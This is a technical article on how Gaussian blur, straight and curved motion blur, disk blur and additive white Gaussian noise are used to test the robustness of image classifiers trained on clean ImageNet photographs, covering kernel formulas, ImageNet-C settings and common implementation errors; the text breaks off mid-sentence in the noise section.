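# Gaussian blur, white Gaussian noise and motion blur as tests of image classifiers trained on clean images

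## What the three distortions are and what they test

Gaussian blur, additive white Gaussian noise and motion blur are three ways of degrading a digital photograph by formula. Computer vision researchers use them to test image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category, mainly to find out whether a classifier trained on clean, sharp pictures still works on poorer ones. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested VGG-16, one of the strongest neural networks of the time, on distorted versions of a photograph of a Persian cat. The network labelled the original correctly, but it labelled the picture "toy poodle" after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels and "chow-chow" after random noise with a variance of 50. That noise is slight, shifting a typical pixel by about 7 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to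 255. The network still classified the picture correctly when Dodge and Karam compressed it or lowered its contrast.

One hand-picked cat shows only that such errors happen. Finding out how often they happen takes many images and a fixed procedure.

### The classifier and its training images

A greyscale image is stored as a rectangular array of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), one per pixel. A colour image has three such arrays, for red, green and blue. A classifier takes these numbers and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

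Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the class the classifier rates most probable is the true one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the five rated most probable. Top-5 is used because many ImageNet photographs show several objects, while the label usually names only the dominant one. Top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1, so a top-5 figure from one paper and a top-1 figure from another are not comparable.

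The tester measures the network's accuracy on labelled photographs it did not train on, then distorts every photograph with the same formula at the same strength and measures again. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the original labels still apply and nobody has to collect or label new pictures. But if the blur is strong enough to erase the cat, the tester learns nothing about the network from a wrong answer.

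The photographs on which these networks trained are usually called "pristine". Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, use the word for images without blur, noise or similar damage, and point out that most large datasets contain little else. This is because people choose which photographs to share. ImageNet's pictures come from Flickr, and Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, note that users tend to take several shots of the same thing and upload the best. Blurred and badly exposed shots are therefore rarely uploaded. Images from a robot, a surveillance camera or a phone pointed at a plant to identify it are not selected in this way.

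Researchers normally measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out images from the same collection as its training images, selected in the same way. As Vasiljevic and colleagues argue, a high score on ImageNet's own test images indicates how well a classifier will do on similar high-quality images, but not on others.

### The three distortions

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve whose standard deviation, $\sigma_b$, is measured in pixels. A larger $\sigma_b$ blurs the image more. Gaussian blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, and Dodge and Karam mention that it can also stand in for small or distant objects that the camera records at low resolution. It only approximates real defocus, because an unfocused lens spreads each point of light into a copy of its aperture, typically a disk with a distinct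 edge, whereas a Gaussian fades out gradually.

Motion blur averages pixels along a line or a path. A camera sensor collects light throughout the exposure, so if the camera or the subject moves during it, points in the scene leave streaks across several pixels. Straight streaks imitate steady movement, and irregular, curved ones imitate a shaking hand. Unlike Gaussian blur, straight motion blur has a direction, so a horizontal blur smears vertical edges but leaves horizontal stripes unchanged.

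Additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN) adds a random number to every pixel value, separately in each colour channel. The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_n$, in the same units as the pixel values. "White" means the number at one pixel has no relation to the number at any other. Dodge and Karam use AWGN to model a low-quality camera sensor. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates it with poor light.

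Borkar and Karam reasonably call Gaussian blur and additive white Gaussian noise "conflicting" distortions. Blur removes an object's edges and contours, while noise leaves them in place but covers them with fine detail that isn't part of the scene. Averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses noise but blurs the picture, and sharpening a blurred picture amplifies any noise in it. Testers use both distortions because a network that copes with one may not cope with the other.

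### Average case and worst case

All three distortions are training-free, meaning that a fixed formula produces them without optimisation or access to the network under test. The tester chooses only the strength. Noise is random, but it is drawn the same way for every network.

An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an image chosen to make one particular network fail. Someone searches for it with an optimisation algorithm or by exploiting what is known of the network's internal structure, and the result can be invisible to a person. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the same distinction, describing common corruptions as changes to how an image looks but not to what it shows, which nobody crafts to fool a network. Dodge and Karam argue for studying ordinary distortions because carefully chosen noise hardly ever occurs in practice,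 while faults in capture, transmission and storage occur all the time. That argument seems right for an app that identifies plants, but it is much weaker for a system that somebody has a motive to deceive.

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast into two formulas. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its true class and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which clean images come. For a set $C$ of distortions $c$, their measure of corruption robustness is

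$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big],$$

which is the accuracy on distorted images, averaged over the distortions. Adversarial robustness often takes the form

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

the accuracy under the most harmful added pattern $\delta$ whose size stays below a small budget $b$. (Read literally, this picks a single $\delta$ for all images. Attacks usually compute a new one for each.)

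The first formula doesn't limit how much a distortion in $C$ may change the image, as long as the label still holds. It also doesn't guarantee that a network does well in every case, since a network with a high average can still fail badly on one distortion in the set or on a particular draw of the noise.

Averaging results across distortions requires a weight for each one. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the weights to approximate how often each distortion occurs in the real world, but nobody has good figures for that, and their own benchmark counts every type equally. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* points out that two distortions overlap if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, and a benchmark that contains both may then give too much weight to a single weakness.

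Average-case and worst-case robustness are separate but related properties. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a method designed to defend against adversarial perturbations. Attackers had already found a way past this defence, but it still made the network's predictions considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations such as slight noise and motion blur. A defence that fails against attackers can therefore still help in the average case, and a good result on blur and noise is no evidence of safety against an attacker.

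### Where the test came from

Basu, Karki and colleagues (2015) introduced an early collection of this kind, n-MNIST ("noisy MNIST"), in *Learning Sparse Feature Representations using Probabilistic Quadtrees and Deep Belief Nets*. It contains three damaged versions of MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits: one with white Gaussian noise, one with motion blur, and one with both noise and reduced contrast. They used it to show the merits of a new classification method.

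Digits on a plain background are very different from photographs. Dodge and Karam cited n-MNIST and applied the idea to ImageNet, testing four networks with published weights on 10,000 images under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. Blur and noise hurt performance the most. Dodge and Karam did not test motion blur, but Vasiljevic and colleagues did in the same year, using straight streaks and simulated camera shake.

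By then each group had its own distortions, strengths and test images, so results were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed this in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a fixed set of 15 distortion types at five severities each, applied to ImageNet's validation images. One of their stated aims was to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or picking favourable results, and they asked researchers not to train networks on the benchmark's images. The 15 types include Gaussian noise and motion blur but not Gaussian blur; the closest type is defocus blur.

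### Convolution and spatial frequency

Both kinds of blur are cases of one operation, convolution. If $x(i,j)$ is the value of the sharp image at row $i$ and column $j$, the blurred image is

$$y(i,j)=\sum_{u}\sum_{v}k(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v).$$

The blur kernel $k$ is a small array of weights that add up to one, so blurring doesn't change the picture's overall brightness. For example, in a single row of pixels, the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) turns a sharp edge with the values (0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200) into (0, 0, 50, 150, 200, 200), so the change from 0 to 200 takes three steps instead of one.

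The formula applies the same kernel everywhere in the image. In a real photograph, blur can vary across the image because objects lie at different depths or the camera rotated. Vasiljevic and colleagues acknowledge this but use uniform blur, as most tests do, because it is easier to analyze.

The effect of a kernel is easiest to understand through spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across the image, in cycles per pixel. A slow change from a bright sky to a dark foreground has a low frequency. Fur and sharp edges need high ones. The highest that a row of pixels can carry is 0.5 cycles per pixel, where light and dark alternate from each pixel to the next. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and convolution has the convenient property that it never mixes them: it multiplies the amplitude of each wave by a factor of its own. That factor, as a function of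 frequency, is the transfer function. For the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ it is

$$H(f)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi f),$$

which equals 1 at frequency zero, ½ at 0.25 cycles per pixel and 0 at 0.5. An alternating row of 100, 0, 100, 0 does indeed come out as a uniform 50. Blurs of this sort are low-pass filters: they let slow variation through and weaken fast variation. Noise has no transfer function, because it multiplies nothing. It adds the same power, on average, at every frequency.

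### What photographs are like before the damage

How much a blur removes therefore depends on the image's power spectrum, which is how its variance is divided among spatial frequencies. In photographs, power consistently falls roughly as one over frequency squared. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, writes this law as $A/f^{\gamma}$ and reports that measured values of $\gamma$ are typically near 2. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the observation to work from 1987, including Field's *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, a study of six outdoor scenes from England and Greece. Ruderman and Bialek used photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, and Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, give the exponent they measured as 2 − 0.19, or 1.81. *On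 scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope close to −2 on another standard image set.

The law is only approximate because the slope depends on the subject. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* reports that cartoons, comics and mangas follow it much as natural scenes do, but with slopes that differ significantly from those of face photographs and pictures of household objects.

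Batterman and Woodward describe a model of Ruderman's that shows how such a law could arise. In the model, cardboard cut-outs of many sizes, each in its own shade of grey, fall onto the ground, and later ones partly cover earlier ones. Brightness hardly varies within a cut-out and jumps at its border. If the sizes have the right distribution, the mixture of smooth patches and jumps has the same statistics at every scale, which produces a power law.

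Fine detail in an image is weak even before any distortion is applied. Each doubling of frequency cuts the image's power to about a quarter, while the power of white noise is the same at every frequency, so noise swamps the finest detail first and the coarse layout last. Gaussian blur also removes the finest detail first.

However, the power spectrum gives only the strength of each wave in an image, not where its peaks fall. Simoncelli shows that a random image with the right power spectrum looks like clouds, and that scrambling the positions of the waves in a photograph makes it unrecognisable. Photographs of a cat and a cloudy sky can have the same spectrum, so no calculation from spectra alone can predict which images a classifier will get wrong.

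### A model row of pixels

A simple signal with realistic statistics makes it easier to quantify a blur or a noise level. Engineers who design image compression have for decades modelled a row of pixels as a signal in which neighbouring values are similar and the correlation falls geometrically with distance. Thornton (2026), in *Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups*, notes that the transforms in image and video standards rest on this model, and takes 0.95 as the correlation between neighbours in his example from image coding. *A Class of DCT Approximations Based on the Feig-Winograd Algorithm* (2015) uses the same value. The correlation between pixels $d$ steps apart is then $0.95^{d}$.

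The model needs a contrast as well. A standard deviation of 60 is a reasonable round figure on the 0 to 255 scale, where values spread evenly over the whole range would have one of about 74. The variance of a pixel is then $60^2 = 3{,}600$. The variance of the difference between two neighbours is much smaller:

$$2\times 3{,}600\times(1-0.95)=360.$$

Neighbouring pixels thus typically differ by about 19 grey levels, against about 85 for two unrelated pixels. A filter that detects edges works on the differences between neighbours, and slight noise affects these proportionally more than it affects single pixels. The noise in the Persian cat example has a variance of 50, so it raises the variance of a pixel from 3,600 to 3,650, or 1.4 per cent. But both pixels in a difference have their own noise, so the variance of the difference rises from 360 to 460, or 28 per cent.

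Two of this model's simplifications can mislead. If its values follow a Gaussian distribution, as the compression literature usually assumes, the row has no real edges. Differences of around 19 occur all along it, whereas a photograph has long smooth stretches with occasional large jumps. The row's spectrum is also too steep. Its power falls roughly as one over frequency squared over most of its range, whereas the power of a row from an image that obeyed the one-over-frequency-squared law exactly would fall only as one over frequency.

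## Applying Gaussian blur and motion blur

The kernel alone determines what a uniform blur does to an image. Anyone who wants to know how strong a test was, or whether two papers applied the same blur, therefore has to look at the kernel. For Gaussian blur its weights are

$$k(u,v)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma_b^2}\right),$$

where $u$ and $v$ count pixels from the centre and $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials, so that the weights add up to one. With $\sigma_b=2$, blurring a single row gives the centre pixel a weight of about 0.20, its immediate neighbours 0.18 each and the pixels four steps away 0.03 each. The two-dimensional kernel is the product of a row kernel and a column kernel, so a program can blur all the rows first and then all the columns. For a 13 by 13 kernel this takes 26 multiplications per pixel instead of 169.

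The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, so the transfer function is

$$H(f)=\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma_b^2 f^2),\qquad f^2=f_x^2+f_y^2,$$

with $f_x$ and $f_y$ the frequencies along the rows and the columns. The direction of a wave makes no difference. Take $\sigma_b=2$ and a wave that repeats every 10 pixels, which has a frequency of 0.1. The exponent is $-2\pi^2\times4\times0.01=-0.79$, and 45 per cent of the amplitude survives. At 0.25 cycles per pixel the exponent is −4.93 and only 0.7 per cent survives.

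Setting $H$ to one half gives $f=0.187/\sigma_b$, which is convenient for judging any published setting. At $\sigma_b=1$, waves about 5 pixels long lose half their amplitude. At $\sigma_b=6$, waves 32 pixels long lose half, and only seven of those fit across an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet networks.

Successive Gaussian blurs combine by adding their variances. If a photograph already has slight blur equivalent to a $\sigma_b$ of 1, a test blur of 1 brings the total to 1.4, while a test blur of 6 brings it only to 6.1. Slight blur in the original photographs therefore matters at the weakest test settings but hardly at all at the strongest.

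The formula for $H$ also becomes inaccurate when $\sigma_b$ is well below one pixel, because a few sampled weights approximate a Gaussian poorly. With $\sigma_b=0.4$, the weights along a row are roughly 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04. This kernel keeps 84 per cent of the amplitude at the highest frequency, 0.5 cycles per pixel, where the formula gives 45 per cent. The kernel's actual standard deviation is 0.28 pixels.

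### Cutting the kernel off

A Gaussian never quite reaches zero, so a program has to stop the kernel somewhere and rescale the remaining weights. Dodge and Karam set the width of the window to four times the standard deviation, which cuts the curve at two standard deviations on either side. That discards only 4.6 per cent of the weight in each dimension, but it is the weight farthest from the centre, which contributes most to the spread. The standard deviation of what remains is

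$$\sigma_b\sqrt{1-\frac{2\times2\times0.054}{0.954}}\approx0.88\,\sigma_b,$$

where 0.054 is the height of the standard bell curve at 2 and 0.954 the area between −2 and 2. A nominal $\sigma_b$ of 2 with eight weights per row thus comes to 1.76, and 52 per cent of the amplitude survives at 0.1 cycles per pixel instead of 45. (Nine weights per row, which allow a centre pixel, give 1.85.) Dodge and Karam's settings from 1 to 9 are really closer to a range from 0.9 to 8.

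A window of fixed size distorts the scale much more. *Learning Degraded Image Classification with Restoration Data Fidelity* (Lin, 2021) kept the Gaussian kernel at 13 pixels and changed only $\sigma_b$. A nominal $\sigma_b$ of 4 then gives an actual standard deviation of 3.1, and a nominal 8 gives 3.6. As $\sigma_b$ grows, the kernel approaches a plain 13-pixel average, whose standard deviation of 3.7 is the upper limit. Accuracy plotted against nominal $\sigma_b$ would therefore level off at high values, which a reader could easily mistake for robustness to strong blur.

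Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*, went the other way. They chose the width $k_b$ of the kernel, from 3 to 51 pixels, and computed the standard deviation from it:

$$\sigma_b=0.3\left(\frac{k_b-1}{2}-1\right)+0.8.$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels for the smallest kernel and 8.0 for the largest. The largest kernel extends 25 pixels to each side, or just over three standard deviations, so truncation hardly affects their strong blurs. Their horizontal axis shows kernel width, so a blur labeled 51 in their results is about as strong as one labeled 9 in Dodge and Karam's, where the label is the standard deviation.

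### Straight motion blur

The simplest motion blur gives equal weight to $L$ pixels in a line. Summing $L$ equally spaced samples of a wave gives the transfer function

$$H(f)=\frac{\sin(\pi L f)}{L\sin(\pi f)},$$

where $f$ is now the frequency along the direction of motion. For motion at an angle $\theta$ to the rows, $f=f_x\cos\theta+f_y\sin\theta$. A wave that varies only at right angles to the motion has $f=0$ and passes through unchanged. Vasiljevic and colleagues point to this as the main statistical difference between motion blur and defocus, which weakens high frequencies equally in all directions.

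With $L=8$, 64 per cent of the amplitude survives at 1/16 cycles per pixel and 24 per cent at 0.1. Nothing survives at 1/8, because each average covers one full wave, which has equal amounts of light and dark. The amplitude also falls to zero at higher multiples of 1/8. Between these zeros, part of the wave survives. At 3/16 the factor is −0.22, where the minus sign means that light and dark swap places.

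An 8-pixel line has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(8^2-1)/12}=2.3$ pixels, so motion blur of this length spreads light along the motion about as far as a Gaussian blur with $\sigma_b=2.3$. But the two affect fine detail differently. The Gaussian leaves less than 3 per cent of the amplitude at 3/16 cycles per pixel, while motion blur removes certain frequencies completely and preserves more of the amplitude at the others, inverting some.

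A motion-blur line with an even number of pixels has no centre pixel, so it also shifts the image by half a pixel. Roy and colleagues avoided this by using only odd lengths, from 1 to 31. They blurred only horizontally, while Lin blurred only at 45 degrees. Testing at one angle can give misleading results for classes whose features run mostly in one direction, such as zebras or window blinds, and random angles avoid this.

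### Soft-ended lines and curved paths

ImageNet-C's motion blur is also straight, but its weights fall off along the line like a Gaussian. The benchmark's original code applied it with ImageMagick, an image-processing library. PHP's manual for the same function describes it as convolution with a Gaussian of a given radius and standard deviation at a given angle, and recommends a radius larger than the standard deviation. The Python package yamle, which contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, lists five pairs of radius and standard deviation for large images, from (10, 3) to (20, 15), and picks a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees for each blur.

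In yamle's version the line is centred on the pixel and stops at the radius. At the fourth level, (15, 12), it ends 1.25 standard deviations from the centre, where the weights are still 46 per cent of the central one. The top two levels are therefore close to a plain average over 31 and 41 pixels. Cutting off the line reduces their standard deviations from 12 and 15 pixels to about 8 and 10.

Kornia, a library of image operations for neural networks, varies the weights with a direction setting that runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the weights along the line are equal, and other values put more weight towards the front or the back. Albumentations' *Blur functional transforms* describes a motion kernel with a similar setting. The description "motion blur, length 15" is therefore not enough to identify the kernel.

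Simulating camera shake requires a blur kernel that follows a curved path. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Song and Cheung, 2017) generates the kernel by random walk, adding one pixel at a time in a random direction, up to a size of 4. A random walk often doubles back on itself. If the size is the number of steps, the path ends a root-mean-square distance of 2 pixels from its start, half as far as a straight line would reach, which is a mild blur for a photograph.

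Vasiljevic and colleagues drew smoother and longer paths. They placed six control points at random on a 15 by 15 grid, ran a spline (a smooth curve) through them, varied the intensity along the curve and centred the result in a 17 by 17 kernel. They made 100 such kernels for testing and assigned one to each validation image by a fixed rule, so every network received the same blurred images. Using the same kernels for every network matters more for camera shake than for Gaussian blur, because two random paths can spread the light by very different amounts.

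deepinv's *MotionBlurGenerator*, part of a software library for image restoration, draws the horizontal and vertical positions from two independent Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose nearby values are correlated. A length setting of 0.3 controls how quickly the path changes direction. (The documentation calls the covariance Matérn 3/2, but the formula it prints is the one for Matérn 5/2, which gives smoother paths.) None of these recipes comes from measurements of a particular person's hands, and only real photographs can show how well they match real shake.

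### What blur takes from the model row

On the model row of pixels from the previous section, with its variance of 3,600 and correlation of $0.95^d$, these kernels turn into concrete losses. Averaging $L$ neighbouring pixels leaves a variance of

$$\frac{3{,}600}{L^2}\left[L+2\sum_{d=1}^{L-1}(L-d)\,0.95^{d}\right].$$

For $L=8$ this is 3,161, a loss of 12 per cent. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight pixels, so their difference is just the difference between the pixel that enters and the pixel that leaves, divided by eight. Its variance is

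$$\frac{2\times3{,}600\times(1-0.95^{8})}{64}\approx38,$$

against 360 before the blur, a loss of 89 per cent. A typical step from one pixel to the next shrinks from 19 grey levels to 6. The blurred row is still nearly as varied as the original, but most of the contrast that an edge detector would respond to has gone.

Gaussian blur along the row has a similar effect. With $\sigma_b=2$, it removes about 10 per cent of the variance and 88 per cent of the variance of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weakest ImageNet-C setting, $\sigma_b=1$, removes 5 and 74 per cent respectively, and the strongest, $\sigma_b=6$, removes 27 and 97 per cent. Level 1 therefore already removes about three quarters of the finest contrast, and the higher levels mainly add damage to coarser structure.

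The model's spectrum is too steep, as the previous section explained. If a row's power instead fell as one over frequency, from one cycle per 256 pixels up to 0.5 cycles per pixel, the same 8-pixel motion blur would remove nearly half of the row's variance and 96 per cent of its neighbour-difference variance. The 12 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of spectrum, but the near-total loss of neighbour differences occurs with either one.

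In two dimensions, the direction of the blur also matters. Suppose the correlation between pixels falls with distance in the same way along columns as along rows. A horizontal 8-pixel motion blur then reduces both the variance of the pixels and the variance of differences between vertical neighbours by only 12 per cent. Gaussian blur with $\sigma_b=2$ reduces the variance of differences between neighbours by 89 per cent in both directions.

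Zhou and colleagues measured something similar inside a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs. They computed how steeply the outputs of the last convolutional layer changed from place to place, and recorded the variance of that steepness. The variance fell for images with motion blur or defocus blur. They interpret this as a loss of edge and texture information, which fits the calculation above, although steepness in a late layer is only an indirect measure of edges in the image.

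### Defocus blur and Gaussian blur

The 15 scored distortions of ImageNet-C include four blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. Gaussian blur is one of four extra types, along with speckle noise, spatter and saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied the extra types for researchers to adjust their methods on, because fitting a network to the scored types would exaggerate its robustness.

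The defocus kernel is a disk, with equal weights inside a radius $r$ and zero outside. Its standard deviation along any axis is $r/2$, so a disk of radius 4 corresponds to a Gaussian with $\sigma_b=2$. The disk's transfer function is

$$H(f)=\frac{2J_1(2\pi r f)}{2\pi r f},$$

where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, a standard curve that oscillates and slowly dies away. It first reaches zero at $f=0.61/r$. With $r=4$ and $\sigma_b=2$, the two kernels compare as follows.

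| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Amplitude left by the disk | Amplitude left by the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39% | 45% |
| 0.152 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.204 | 13%, inverted | 4% |

Gaussian blur and disk blur are almost interchangeable at low frequencies, where photographs have most of their power. At higher frequencies, disk blur is more like motion blur in that it removes some frequencies and inverts the contrast of others, but it does this in every direction.

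Disk blur and Gaussian blur seem to be fairly matched in strength when their standard deviations are equal. When Vasiljevic and colleagues blurred ImageNet images and rescaled them to 256 pixels, VGG-16 reached a top-5 accuracy of 61.0 per cent with a disk of radius 8 and 62.4 per cent with a Gaussian of the same standard deviation, $\sigma_b=4$. However, this comparison covers only one network and one pair of settings.

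If the rule holds more generally, it weakens the separation that Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted between the extra corruptions and the scored ones. ImageNet-C's disks have radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which would correspond to Gaussians with standard deviations of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The extra Gaussian blur uses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the middle three levels would match exactly. A method tuned on the extra Gaussian blur would then have been tuned on something very close to one of the scored types.

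For 32-pixel images, defocus blur at the first three levels is weak Gaussian blur. The disk radii at these levels are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a disk that small contains only its centre pixel. The code then smooths the disk's jagged edge with a Gaussian, so the resulting kernel is only that Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

### Published settings

The table lists the blur strengths in the main tests, all in pixels. The ImageNet-C values come from yamle's copy of the ImageNet-C code, which treats any image wider than 64 pixels as large.

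| Test | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | Disk (defocus) blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam | σ 1 to 9 in steps of 1 | none | none |
| ImageNet-C, large images | σ 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | (radius, σ): (10, 3), (15, 5), (15, 8), (15, 12), (20, 15) | radius 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| ImageNet-C code, 64-pixel images | σ 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 | (10, 1), (10, 1.5), (10, 2), (10, 2.5), (12, 3) | radius 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 |
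| ImageNet-C code, 32-pixel images | σ 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 | (6, 1), (6, 1.5), (6, 2), (8, 2), (9, 2.5) | radius 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| Vasiljevic and colleagues | σ 4, 8 | lines of 4 and 8, horizontal and vertical; camera shake within 17 × 17 | radius 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | none | random walk, size 0 to 4 | radius 0 to 4 |
| Roy and colleagues | σ 0.8 to 8.0 (kernel 3 to 51 wide) | horizontal line, 1 to 31 | none |

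The severity of a blur depends on the size of the image. A $\sigma_b$ of 1 pixel is the weakest ImageNet-C setting on a 224-pixel image and the strongest on a 32-pixel one. The small-image settings are mild in pixels but fairly severe relative to the objects shown. The strongest $\sigma_b$ is 3.1 per cent of the width of a 32-pixel image and 2.7 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel one, and the weakest is 1.25 and 0.4 per cent respectively. The nominal value overstates the weakest small-image blur, however, because a sampled Gaussian with a nominal $\sigma_b$ of 0.4 has an actual $\sigma_b$ of 0.28, as explained earlier.

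An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The change in kernels may be part of the reason, but small images also hold less detail, and different networks classify them.

Zhou and colleagues drew blur settings from the same range, 0 to 4 pixels, for 28-pixel handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs. Four pixels is a seventh of the width of a digit image but less than a fiftieth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. The same setting also differs in strength between kinds of blur. They note that motion blur spreads over a smaller area than disk blur at the same setting, and that it harmed digit recognition less. Ranking the two blurs by harm at equal settings would therefore mostly compare their kernel sizes.

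### Implementation errors

Some mistakes in applying a blur change the result without making the image look obviously wrong. One is using a kernel whose weights don't sum to one, which easily happens when a program draws a line and then rotates it. Suppose a program rotates a 9-pixel line with weights of 1/9 by 45 degrees, giving each new pixel the value of the nearest old one. Diagonal pixels are farther apart, so the rotated line covers only seven pixels. The weights then sum to 7/9, which makes every image 22 per cent darker, so the test measures blur and darkening together. If the sum exceeds one, bright areas clip to white.

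Dividing the kernel by its sum after the rotation corrects this error. Vasiljevic and colleagues state that all their kernels sum to one. The motion blur in yamle rotates its kernel but does not rescale it. Its smooth interpolation should keep the error far below that of the example, but the brightness can still depend slightly on the random angle.

Rewrites of the ImageNet-C motion blur introduce discrepancies of their own. The original uses ImageMagick, which can be awkward to install, and several packages have replaced it. Rusak and Mitzkus (2020) removed the dependency in *imagecorruptions 1.1.2* by rewriting the motion blur in Python, and yamle also uses a Python rewrite. In ImageMagick, an angle of zero produces a horizontal streak, according to webCOMAND's *#IMAGE MotionBlur*, a manual for software built on the library. yamle's code instead draws the line in a column of the kernel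 before rotating it, although a comment calls the kernel horizontal. For angles between −45 and 45 degrees, the original streaks are therefore closer to horizontal and yamle's closer to vertical.

The direction of motion blur may hardly matter for an average over many classes. In the test by Vasiljevic and colleagues, with a blur length of 8 pixels, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy was 83.3 per cent for horizontal blur and 82.5 per cent for vertical blur. Direction could matter for a single class with a strong orientation, or for a network trained on one direction and tested on the other.

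The shape of the streak also differs. ImageMagick's code starts the Gaussian at the pixel and runs it in one direction, while yamle centres it on the pixel. At the weakest setting, with σ = 3, the one-sided streak has a standard deviation of about 1.9 pixels and shifts the picture by about 2 pixels. The centred streak has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and does not shift the picture. A score from a rewritten version is therefore not strictly comparable with a published ImageNet-C score, even when the settings are identical.

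Many image libraries compute correlation instead of convolution, because they slide the kernel over the picture without first rotating it by 180 degrees. The result is the same for a Gaussian, a disk or a centred straight line, but asymmetric kernels are affected. A one-sided streak points the opposite way, and a curved camera path comes out rotated by 180 degrees. This does not harm accuracy on average, but it will confuse anyone who tries to undo the blur with the original kernel.

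Near the border of the image, the kernel extends past the last pixel, so the missing values have to be filled in. Kornia offers four options: a constant, a mirror image, repetition of the last pixel, or pixels from the opposite side. If the constant is zero, the picture gets a dark frame. With $\sigma_b=2$, a uniform area of brightness 200 falls to about 120 at the edge and 72 in the corner. Stronger blur widens the frame. At $\sigma_b=6$, a band two standard deviations wide along the border takes up 20 per cent of a $224\times224$ image. Mirroring or repetition avoids the frame, as does blurring a larger image and then cropping off enough of the border.

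The order of preprocessing steps is a common source of error, because resizing an image after blurring it changes the blur's strength in pixels. Version 3.1.0 of TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-C corrected the order of cropping and resizing, so results from the earlier version may not match later ones.

Two simple checks catch most of these faults. Any blur should leave a uniform grey image unchanged. If it doesn't, either the kernel doesn't sum to 1 or the border handling is wrong. Blurring a single white pixel on a black background produces an image of the kernel, which shows its direction, its shift and where it is cut off. This second check needs fractional pixel values, because at $\sigma_b=6$ the brightest pixel in the result is only about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

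Blurring stored pixel values differs from real blur because those values are not proportional to light. Cameras store brightness as roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, which gives dark tones more of the available values. Real blur mixes light before this encoding, but the ImageNet-C code in yamle averages the encoded values after only dividing them by 255. The difference is small for mid-tones of similar brightness but large for highlights. For example, if a white pixel moves across 8 pixels on a black background, averaging the stored values leaves a streak of brightness 32. Converting to light before averaging, then converting back, gives about 99.

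A tester who wants to imitate a camera should convert pixel values to light intensities before blurring. Even then, the streak from a lamp that was too bright for the sensor will be too faint, because the lamp is stored as 255 whatever its true brightness. A tester who wants scores comparable with published ImageNet-C results has to skip the conversion and accept that streaks and glows from bright lights will be dimmer than in real photographs.

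## Adding white Gaussian noise

Adding noise takes less code than blurring, because there is no kernel to choose. If $x$ is the stored value of one pixel in one colour channel, the noisy value is

$$y=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_n^2).$$

The program draws a new $\varepsilon$ for each channel of each pixel. It then clips the result, replacing values below black with black and values above white with white. The only setting is $\sigma_n$.

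"Additive" means that the noise is drawn independently of $x$. Dark and bright pixels receive the same spread of noise, and the variances of the image and the noise add. Before clipping, subtracting the clean image from the noisy one recovers the noise exactly.

"Gaussian" describes the distribution of the noise at a single pixel. About 95 per cent of noise values lie within two standard deviations of zero, so with a $\sigma_n$ of 20 grey levels, about one pixel value in twenty changes by more than 40. The variance of the distribution matters more than its exact shape, because the sum of the noise over many pixels is close to Gaussian whatever the shape.

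"White" describes how the noise at different pixels is related. Along a row of $N$ pixels, the noise at frequency $u/N$ has the amplitude
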